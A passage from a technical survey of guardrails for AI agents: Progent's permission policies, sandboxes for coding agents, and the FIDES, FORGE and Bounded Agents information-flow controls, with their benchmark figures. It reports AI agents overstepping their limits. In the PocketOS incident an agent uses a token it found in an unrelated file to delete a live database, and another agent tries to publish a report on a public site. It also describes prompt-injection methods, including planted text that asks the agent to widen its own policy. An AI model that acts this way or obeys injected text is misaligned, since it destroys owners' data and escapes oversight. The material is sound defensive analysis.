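which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Progent accepts a narrowing automatically. It treats any other change as an expansion, which needs approval. Replacing one permitted payee with another is an expansion, even though the agent can still pay only one account, because the old policy would have refused the new payee.

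What happens to the bill depends on how broad the first draft is:

| Stage | Broad first draft | Tight first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | May read this bill and pay any amount to anyone | May read this bill |
| After it reads the bill | May pay up to $240 to account 7731 (a narrowing, accepted automatically) | May pay up to $240 to account 7731 (an expansion, needs approval) |
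| After it pays | Probably no change | Probably no change |

AgentDojo's bank has 11 tools. In this example the other nine, including the one that changes the password, remain closed throughout.

The last row shows a weakness. Progent assumes that calls such as sending an email or writing a file bring in no new information, so the model in step 1 normally skips the update. A payment is a similar call, so the permission to pay $240 would stay open and the agent could pay the bill twice. Progent's rules can't prevent this by counting payments because they are stateless. The policy would have to close the payment tool after use, which Progent would accept as a narrowing if a person or model proposed it.

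The broad draft can also fail if an attacker has added a second account number to the bill and the model that updates the policy misidentifies it as the payee's. Changing "anyone" to "the attacker's account" narrows the policy, so Progent accepts the change without approval. The solver can verify that the policy has become narrower, but not whose account it still allows. With the tight draft, an approver has to accept the account number before the agent can pay. This is safer only if the approver checks the number against something other than the bill.

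### Who may expand the policy

Without policy updates, the agent can't take an action if the need for it becomes clear only partway through the task. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o completed 13 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks when its policies stayed as drafted, and 19 when a model could update them. The paper's example is an agent that collects colleagues' hobbies from Slack for a company website. One colleague has posted only a link to a blog, so the agent needs to open a web page, though nothing in the request suggested it would.

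But the tool result that reveals a legitimate need may also contain an attacker's instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such a result could lead Progent to loosen its policy. In the earlier version's tests, the risk depended heavily on which model wrote the updates. When Llama 3.3 70B managed the policies, no attack in the Slack environment succeeded if the drafted policies stayed fixed, but 35.2% succeeded if they were updated. With GPT-4o, updates raised the figure only from zero to 1.0%.

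Even GPT-4o was vulnerable to an attacker who knew about the updates. When the researchers added a line to the planted text asking the model to update the policy to permit the tools or arguments the attack needed, attack success in the bank environment rose from 2.8% to 12.5%. Ordinary attacks had succeeded 9.7% of the time with fixed drafts, so fixed drafts would probably have been safer than updates against this attack. In the other environments, the added line made little difference.

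The current version adds the solver and the approval step. The owner can choose to approve all expansions, deny them all, set rules for particular tools or ask a person. If all expansions are denied, the agent again can't get a tool it discovers it needs partway through the task, and if all are approved, the model that wrote the update makes the decision.

Asking a person works if the person can judge the request. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated careful user rejects any expansion that adds a malicious address. A real user who sees an unfamiliar account number often can't tell whether it is malicious. Frequent requests would also tire the person out on a long job, as they do with short-lived tokens.

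A developer can avoid some of these requests with a fixed rule, similar to AWS's rule about looked-up accounts. If one tool looks up payees in a trusted address book, the rule can allow payments to any account the tool returns, so an attacker would have to get into the address book. The rule wouldn't help with a bill from a new company.

Permissions can also accumulate over a long run, because an approved expansion stays in force until a later update removes it. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a prompt injection that could exploit this by telling the agent to wait until the user gives it a task that requires the right tools. For example, an agent might read a planted instruction in the morning and not get permission to send emails until the afternoon, when the instruction would still be in its history. AgentDojo doesn't test this kind of attack because it doesn't give an agent several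 tasks in a row.

### Progent's results

In the main tests of the current version, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to manage the policies:

| Test set | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

On AgentDojo, the first draft of the policy, written before the agent had read anything, reduced attack success to 2.5% on its own, so it provided most of the protection. The approver accepted every expansion of the policy, to simulate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore added no protection in this test, and the 1.0% result reflects GPT-4o's judgment about what to permit.

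The Progent evaluation leaves out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent choose a particular hotel. Progent can't stop these attacks, because an agent booking a hotel needs permission to do so. Progent also doesn't check what the agent tells the user.

On Agent Security Bench, the attacker can offer the agent harmful tools. In the earlier version, 7.3% of these attacks succeeded, most of them with a harmful tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. A handwritten policy that allowed only trusted tools stopped every attack. The developer knows which tools are trusted, while a model that drafts a policy has only their names and descriptions.

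The earlier version also has exact figures for AgentDojo's tool filter, again with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Tool filter | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

The filter did worst against attacks in the banking tasks, where 15.3% succeeded, compared with 2.8% for Progent. Many users and many attackers there want to send money, so a list of allowed tools can't separate their requests, but a condition on the recipient can. The filter reduced completion of ordinary tasks most in Slack, from 95.2% to 71.4%. Progent, which could add tools later, completed 90.5% of those tasks.

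Under attack, however, the agent completed as many user tasks with the filter as with Progent. The filter also adds much less overhead, because it calls a model only once per task. Progent's updates took an average of 7.2 seconds per task, longer than the 4.5 seconds the agent needed, though checking the tool calls took only 0.002 seconds.

Progent helps less when the model already resists attacks. Without a defence, only 7.2% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progent reduced this to 1.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 87.6% to 83.5%. An owner might accept that loss for an agent that can move money, but not for one that can only draft emails.

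### How much a plain list of tools achieves

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* measures what each extra layer of detail contributes. GPT-5.2 reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a plan with the necessary tools, any argument values fixed by the request, and the order of the steps. A program then compares the plan with logged AgentDojo runs of an older GPT-4o. The table gives results for 76 tasks. "Live" means the defence was active while the agent worked.

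| Defence | Test | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Live | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | Live | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| The plan's list of tools | Replay | 9.6% | 60.1% |
| Tools and argument values, with free access to the user's own data | Replay | 4.3% | 48.7% to 61.4% |
| Full plan, including the order | Replay | 2.0% | 41.7% to 49.1% |

The lower figure in each range counts a task as failed if the program flagged or blocked any call. The higher figure counts a task as failed only if the program blocked a call, assuming that a person or another model would approve the calls it only flagged.

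A model-written list of tools provides most of the protection. Restricting argument values and the order of calls as well prevents some of the remaining attacks, but it interferes with more legitimate work. Adding order to a plan that already specified tools and argument values cut attack success by only about two percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call, from 16.2% to 31.1%. Legitimate calls get blocked because many tasks can be done in several orders and the plan contains only one.

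The tool filter's result also differs from the one in the Progent paper, where the filter lowered task success by 13 points. Here it did not lower task success at all. The two comparisons used different versions of GPT-4o, and the Progent paper used all 97 tasks, so it is unclear how much ordinary work the filter usually prevents.

### Why the replayed figures are biased

The replayed and live rows in this table measure different things, because a replay can't show what an agent does after a refusal. The replay counts an attack as stopped if the plan would have blocked its first harmful call. Suppose the plan leaves out the payment tool but allows scheduled transfers. A live agent that was blocked from sending money to the attacker might schedule a transfer instead. The log contains no such second attempt, so the replayed attack success rate is probably too low.

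The measured task success rate is probably too low as well. If an agent looked up a contact it didn't need, and the plan would have blocked the lookup, the replay counts the whole task as failed, even though a live agent could have carried on without the contact.

The replay also can't show any improvement in task success, because it counts a task as completed only if the unguarded agent completed it. Its result can therefore never exceed 67.1%. The live tool filter reached 69.7%, perhaps because a shorter list helped the agent choose the right tool, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In the logged runs, the agent had the full list and sometimes used tools it might have done without.

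Because of these biases, we can't reliably compare the replayed list's 9.6% attack success rate with the filter's 6.5%. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures also overlap.

A live test could settle this, and the paper describes an attempt with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The planted instructions reached the agent in all 20 attacked runs, but it followed none of them, even without a defence. The test ended because the plan had nothing to prevent. A useful live test would need a weaker agent or stronger attacks.

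### Recovering blocked work without reading tool results

The plans listed an average of 4.1 tools out of the 11 to 28 available. About 15% of the logged runs without an attack used a tool that the plan had left out. The simplest remedy was to let the agent read the user's own emails, files and other data without checking the plan. With the plain list of tools, this cut the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%. Attack success at the first harmful step didn't change, since the attacker still needed the agent to send or change something.

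A guardrail has to restrict which web pages an agent can open, because the agent can leak data by writing it into a web address. With the full plan, letting the agent open any web page raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%.

The paper also tested a second model that reviews calls the plan would have stopped. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls with their arguments, but no tool results. When the plan covered tools and argument values, and the agent could read the user's own data freely, the second model allowed 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of 226 harmful ones. This test was also a replay, and the attacks weren't designed to get past this model.

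Progent's updating model reads the tool results, so it can find the account number in a bill, but it also reads anything an attacker has planted in them. The reviewer doesn't see most of that text, although an agent may copy some of it into a call's arguments. The reviewer therefore can't check where an argument came from. If the agent asks to pay $240 to account 7731, the reviewer can confirm that the user wanted a bill paid, but not that the account number was on the bill.

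## Removing access in the machine and its credentials: coding agents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent did this with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

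### What the credential allowed

As PocketOS's founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a way to do so and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. An API token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission to use that service. The agent used the token to delete the volume, which took nine seconds.

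Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he didn't know it could delete a volume, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment such as staging. A fourth kind lets outside apps act with permissions granted by a user. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made this the easiest kind to create.

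Both accounts can be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that can only change domains. A token for staging alone should have failed on a live volume. But the domains presumably belonged to the live site, so Crane's token needed access to production, and a production token might still have been able to delete the volume.

Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." On a developer's computer, there is little difference between giving an agent access and the agent finding it, because a program running under the developer's account can normally read every file the developer can.

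The agent also had written rules, including one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane counts this rule as a safeguard that failed, but read literally, it covers only git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent sent a web request. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, as is the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

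Agents differ in how they treat credentials they find. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with the same rules file. OpenCode with a DeepSeek model committed most of the boundary violations, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never used the token it found. But the PocketOS agent was also running a Claude model, so a good test result for one program doesn't guarantee that another will behave as well.

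### One tool that can do almost anything

Progent can protect a bank password by blocking the one tool that changes it. But a coding agent's main tool runs lines of text as commands, so the same tool lists files, runs tests, installs software, sends web requests and starts programs the agent has just written. Without this tool, the agent can't test its code. The effect of a command also often depends on files that a gateway doesn't receive.

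The limits therefore have to apply to the running program. The operating system can enforce them, because a program needs it to open a file or a network connection. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies its permission rules to a command's text before the command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

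### What a command's text can reveal

A check on the text is still useful, and *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) measured its limits. Jing's gate first turns a command into a structured action, made up of a verb, the files it names and the zone of the disk where each file is actually stored. It then returns allow, ask or deny. For `rm report.txt`, which deletes a file, the gate finds the file's location, following any links, and denies the deletion if the file is in a protected zone. The same text can therefore get different results in different folders.

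The gate marks a command as undecidable if part of it only takes its final form while the command is running. Of 216 commands that Jing adapted from an earlier Windows study, 15 fell into this group. The gate also checks each statement separately, so it can't use a value set in one statement to interpret the next.

A command that runs a script contains only the script's name, not its contents, so Jing had the gate read the script's text too when judging the command.

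The gate models only files, so it has no information about what a web request does on the remote server. The deletion request to Railway named no local file. Jing's gate refers most such actions to a person, so it would probably have flagged the request, but it would also have flagged a harmless status query to Railway. In the configuration Jing recommends, only a denial stops a command, so the deletion would have gone ahead even if flagged.

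The gate did well within its own domain. Jing ran 65 test scripts, 57 of which the gate was supposed to deny. Without the gate, 25 of those 57 had a forbidden effect on the machine; with it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. But zero false alarms in only eight scripts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 31%. Jing also wrote the rules, the test cases and the tests, so they may share the same blind spots.

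At first, blocking "ask" results as well as denials stopped all eight harmless scripts, because the gate returned "ask" for comment lines and other standard text around the real commands. Once Jing removed this text before the check, the stricter setting blocked none of the harmless scripts.

Jing also translated the policy into rules for AppArmor, an access-control system for Linux. With AppArmor alone, 8 of the 25 forbidden effects still happened. One reason is that permission to write in a folder also allows a program to destroy the folder's contents. A check on commands can let an agent edit a project but not wipe it. However, AppArmor's rules apply even to programs whose code has not been checked.

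Two of the test scripts targeted Jing's log, which was in a folder they could write to. In the run without the gate, one wiped 47 rows of results. A guardrail's log therefore needs the same protection from the agent as its policy does.

### Files and processes

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The table shows what it restricts when a user turns it on, and how the same limits would have affected the PocketOS agent.

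| Access | Default in Claude Code's sandbox | Effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Only the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | None, because the deletion changed no local file |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer | None, because the token stays readable |
| Network | No address until somebody approves it | A question before the connection to Railway, unless its address was already approved |
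| Programs started by a command | The same limits as the command | The same question, if a script had sent the request |

The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's configuration, including the sandbox's own settings, and to files that run automatically when a command line starts, even in folders where the agent may write. A command that could edit these files could give itself more access later. This protection applies Schneider's condition that the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor.

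Anthropic warns that the sandbox lets the agent read files with credentials by default. The sandbox has no built-in list of such files, so users have to name the ones they want to hide. A list like this would probably have missed PocketOS's token, which was in a file unrelated to the task. Blocking the whole home folder and then allowing the project is safer, but a token inside the project would still be exposed.

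The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, along with connected tool servers, run outside it and follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks a file only in the sandbox settings, the agent can still open it with the reading tool. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

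If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A company that depends on the sandbox should change this default so that Claude Code refuses to start without it.

### Lists of allowed addresses

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection, and a proxy on the same computer relays traffic to approved addresses. The list starts empty. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, also starts with the network off. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's policy for its own staff allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

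File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the user's login keys to an attacker, and that without file limits, the agent could alter the system to get network access.

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached real systems because isolation was missing or had failed. Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* discusses one case, in which a configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access during a security test.

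Rules based on network addresses are coarse. Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a request for the status of a Railway volume from a request to delete it. A team that deploys software through Railway from the same computer would probably have approved Railway's address long before the incident. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can give an agent a way to leak data.

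The list tends to grow during a long job. If the user answers "Yes" to a new address, the address stays open for the rest of the session. If they also choose not to be asked again, it stays open in later sessions too. In auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code avoids this by opening an address only for the command that needs it.

Some common tools don't work in the sandbox, including Docker, which runs software in containers. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved address. Users can exempt commands that need these tools, but those commands then run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

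### After the sandbox blocks a command

When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may propose running it again outside it. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the user has a standing rule that allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A setting turns these retries off, and the agent then has to work within the sandbox's limits or report that it can't.

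The workaround an agent finds may be worse than the original action. In one incident inside Anthropic, an attempt to upload a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the reviewing model blocked this and the user got to choose the next step.

### Credentials an agent can use but not read

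Claude Code can hide a credential from sandboxed commands or replace it with a placeholder. With a placeholder, a command sends its request as usual, and the proxy inserts the real value only if the request is going to an approved address. The agent can't copy the real credential into a log or send it to an unapproved address.

A placeholder keeps the real token from being stolen, but the agent can still misuse it. If Railway's address had been on the approved list, the proxy would have inserted the real token and the deletion would have worked. Preventing that requires checking what the request does. The web version of Claude Code does this for git. The real git credential stays outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches it only after verifying the request, for example by checking that the agent is uploading code to the one branch it may change.

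The simplest protection is a credential that doesn't permit the harmful action, but people and agents tend to pick ones that are too broad. In another of Anthropic's incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewing model detected the mismatch.

Railway now directs agents to a server with a fixed set of tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived and don't stay on disk, so a later agent couldn't find one in an old file. An agent could still do serious harm if one of the tools allowed it, though Abdelwahab writes that because the tools are predefined, it's "not possible for an agent to go rogue".

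PocketOS already separated its test system from its live system, as Replit did after Lemkin's loss. The separation failed because an agent working on the test system could access a credential for the live one. The two systems need separate credentials, and the computer where an agent runs tests shouldn't hold the live system's credential.

### How well people review prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. Users approve 97% of the prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so out of habit, although most of the commands are probably harmless.

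In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

In a study of human attention with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

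The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, so having a tired human review commands as well as the model would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the model blocks harmless commands. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result.

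It also compared real sessions in the two modes that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose the mode and may give the agent different work in each.

A test of prompt injection is less informative about the reviewing model. In auto mode, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without any safeguards, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with a reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside company, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

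Claude Code's auto mode has the second model review most actions, and returns to manual approval after that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex the reviewer replaces the human only when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox. The sandbox's limits on files and network access stay the same.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its figures if such reviews are rare, since users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. However, they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety.

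### Confirming a deletion

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, wouldn't work because an agent can type a name. A message to the owner's phone would work as long as the agent can't read or answer it.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a small working example, Lambert's personal assistant. The assistant can read freely, but the server holds every call that would change something until Lambert confirms it in an app. His approval covers only the exact call he saw and expires after ten minutes. The server assumes a new tool makes changes unless it is labeled otherwise, so forgetting the label leads to an extra confirmation request instead of an unchecked action. The drawback is that the assistant can't make changes while he is away.

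Lambert writes that this kind of control would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but that is true only if the agent had no other route to Railway. His server checks only calls to its own tools, and Cursor's agent sent its request from the command line. Railway's API is a better place for the confirmation, because every deletion request has to go through it.

### Backups out of reach

When the agent deleted the volume, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway has since added the delay to the API. The agent's request would still succeed with the delay, but the owner could reverse it.

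The delay helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its customers were using the data. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 18:00 on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 18:00 on Sunday, before most offices open again. An alert for each deletion would make the delay much more useful.

Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, and according to the Railway documentation that Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

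Railway later recovered the current data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy Railway used, but the data survived because the agent's token, which covered everything in the account, couldn't immediately destroy every copy.

A company can arrange this itself by having a separate system copy the data with its own credential, which the agent's computer never holds. If the system copies the data every night, the company would lose at most about a day of bookings to a deletion. A backup can't undo a leak, so an agent that handles customer records still needs the limits on its network.

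## Limits on combinations of permitted actions: FORGE and Bounded Agents

A leak often combines two actions that are each permitted. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The agent has to read private mail and send mail, so a guardrail like Progent can't remove either tool without blocking the task. But one of the emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. Reading the mailbox and sending an email each pass their own check, but together they leak a private message. Keeping a running total of emails sent doesn't prevent this, because a single email is enough to leak the message.

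### Labels on everything the agent reads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use nearly the same example to introduce FIDES, a guardrail from Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or private. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind, so one untrusted email makes the agent's whole prompt untrusted. Two rules use the labels:

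- The agent may not make a consequential call, such as sending an email, while its prompt contains untrusted content.
- The agent may not send private content to anyone who isn't cleared to read it.

At first the prompt contains only the user's request, which FIDES labels as trusted. Once the agent has read the inbox, the prompt is labeled untrusted and private, so both rules block the email to the attacker, whether or not the model detects the attack. But the rule about untrusted content also blocks the summary that the user asked the agent to send to the manager.

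FIDES can avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. The program stores the emails in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, summarises the emails, and the program stores the summary in another variable. The main model then calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the variable holding the summary. Its prompt is still trusted, so the call can go through if the policy accepts untrusted text as the body of an email. The attacker may be able to distort the summary but can't choose the recipient. CaMeL, another system for securing agents, also uses two models this way, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

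Hiding the text is harder when it determines what the agent should do. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the agent can't choose its tools without learning what the tasks are. The second model can extract details in a fixed format, such as a date, which leaves an attacker less room to insert instructions.

Costa and colleagues report that, with its policies enforced, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1.

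Microsoft added an experimental version to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, one of which tells it to post a file of secrets as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but the file's private label then blocks the comment, and the user gets an approval request.

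Microsoft acknowledges that a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label a tool that reads outside emails therefore turns off the protection against those emails without seeing an error. Lambert's server has a safer default, since it treats an unlabeled tool as one that makes changes. Labels also last, so once an outside bug report enters the prompt, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report. A long run can therefore produce many approval requests.

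### Tracing where an argument came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a monitor that records which messages, tool calls and results may have influenced each later one. Its rules can follow these links back through any number of steps. In simplified form, its rule for the mail example is:

```
untrusted(e) if e came from outside,
             or e depends on something untrusted
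private(e)   if e contains private data,
             or e depends on something private
deny(a)      if a sends data to an outsider
             and untrusted(a) and private(a)
```

FORGE can't determine which parts of a prompt the model used, so it treats each output as depending on every message in the prompt. This can block harmless emails, but missing a real dependency would be worse because the rule would fail to catch some leaks.

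The paper tested this rule with GPT-4.1-mini in five runs under attack. The model sent top-secret plans to the attacker every time when its only protection was a prompt against leaking data, but never when the rule was in place. With the rule, it also completed an ordinary email task in all five trials. But the rule wouldn't stop an agent from mistakenly sending a private contract to the wrong client if nothing untrusted had influenced the email.

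FORGE can also enforce provenance rules, which check where individual arguments came from:

- The recipient must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for this kind of effect, such as a deletion or a password change.
- For most actions on a specific target, the user or the operator's records must supply the target, or the user must give a way to select it.

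Suppose the manager's address is in the operator's records. The two policies then give these results after the agent has read the attacker's email:

| Proposed email | FIDES's rules, with the emails in the prompt | FORGE's provenance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Newest message, to the attacker | Refuse | Refuse, because the address came from the attacker's email |
| Summary, to the manager | Refuse | Allow |
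| An unrelated private document, to the manager | Refuse | Probably allow |

The last row shows a drawback of the finer check. The paper's provenance rules test the recipient but not whether the message body is what the user wanted.

Checking that a target comes from a trusted source is not always enough. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the right file and all the wrong ones appear in the same listing, so FORGE works out which file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. After the agent deletes that file and reads the listing again, another file is the largest, and a naive rule would allow a second deletion. FORGE refuses it if any listing in the agent's history shows a different file as the largest.

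### FORGE's results on AgentDojo

The paper tested both policies inside FORGE, with GPT-4o as the agent, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, five times each. In the runs reported below, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Guardrail | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
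| AgentDojo's tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies in FORGE stopped attacks about equally well. Excluding attacks whose harmful calls FORGE had blocked, the attack success rate was 0.3% under FIDES's rules and 0.2% under the provenance rules. All of the remaining successes came from attacks on the wording of the agent's reply.

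The provenance rules allowed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks because an agent could read an outside document and still act on details from the user. FIDES's rules refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the provenance rules did so in 151. GPT-4o still completed the task in only 10 of those 287 runs and 36 of the 151. Perhaps it recovered more often under the provenance rules because they more often left another permitted way to finish.

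FORGE used FIDES's rules without hiding untrusted text in variables, so this comparison is not a fair test of the complete FIDES system. The 33.2% is best read as the penalty for applying the labels to an ordinary agent.

The tool filter is a stronger competitor here than FIDES's rules. It completed more ordinary tasks than the provenance rules and doesn't require its owner to write a policy, but it let through over three times as many attacks.

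The provenance rules also missed a few harmful actions. In three runs without the repeated request, an attack got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for the highest-rated hotel within a price limit for the same dates. FORGE had no rule that could check the price limit or the rating, so it allowed the booking.

### Handing work to another agent

A main agent might have one sub-agent search a database and another write to a supplier. Information from a private document can then leave through an agent that never opened it. FORGE's links can cross between agents, so the second sub-agent's email still depends on the document if the main agent's message to it did.

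The paper also tested approvals among five agents that looked for links between drugs and medical outcomes. One agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a US government database, and approval given in one session didn't carry over to another. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none and still answered every question correctly. But FORGE's error message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until the request succeeded. The test therefore shows that the agents could follow the procedure, but not that the supervisor would refuse a bad request.

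Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes a simpler approach that doesn't trace data. An agent's permissions consist of allowed resources R, allowed types of action A, allowed classes of data D, and forbidden combinations X. When an agent hands over work, a program outside the model combines its permissions with those of the sub-agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The sub-agent gets only the permissions on both lists, but it inherits every forbidden combination from either. For example:

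| | Allowed actions | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Read, write, send outside | Read and send outside |
| Sub-agent's role | Read, delete, send outside | Read and delete |
| Sub-agent's permissions | Read, send outside | Both pairs |

The sub-agent can't delete anything, so the ban on combining reading and deleting has no effect unless a mistake elsewhere restores that permission. The ban on the other pair still matters because both agents share one history. If the main agent reads private mail and then asks the sub-agent to email a supplier, the gateway blocks the email.

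Muruaga also gives agents budgets for things like irreversible actions, and a sub-agent's budget counts what its parent has already used. He proves that the damage an agent can do can't grow from one agent to the next in a chain. This doesn't by itself limit what ten sub-agents of the same parent can do together in parallel. They need one shared count, or each might use the whole remaining budget.

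### Order, intent and long sessions

The gateway blocks a forbidden pair of actions in either order. If an agent emails a supplier and then tries to read a private document, the gateway refuses the read, even though the document couldn't have influenced the email. Schneider's monitor for files and messages would allow the read, because it forbids only sending after reading.

Rules against pairs of actions can also miss a leak that takes an extra step. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent reads a private document, writes its contents somewhere else and then sends them internally. No two of these actions are forbidden together, so he adds a rule against the whole sequence. But an agent that reads meeting notes, writes a summary and sends it to a colleague follows the same sequence, so the types of action alone can't distinguish the two cases.

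An owner can lift the ban on a pair of actions for one session by declaring that the task needs both. This would allow the task in the original mail example if the manager used an outside address. But the ban would no longer block a second email to the attacker, so that session needs another check on the recipient.

The pairs become more restrictive as a session goes on, because the history only grows. Once an agent has read one private document, it can't send anything outside for the rest of the session. Starting a new session clears the history, but it also lets an agent read in one session and send in the next. Muruaga tested this attack and acknowledges that it works. AgentCore's running totals have the same weakness.

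### How fast the combinations grow

With 20 tools, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 unordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 unordered triples. If order matters, there are 6,840 sequences of three different tools. Adding one more tool creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, any of which might leak data.
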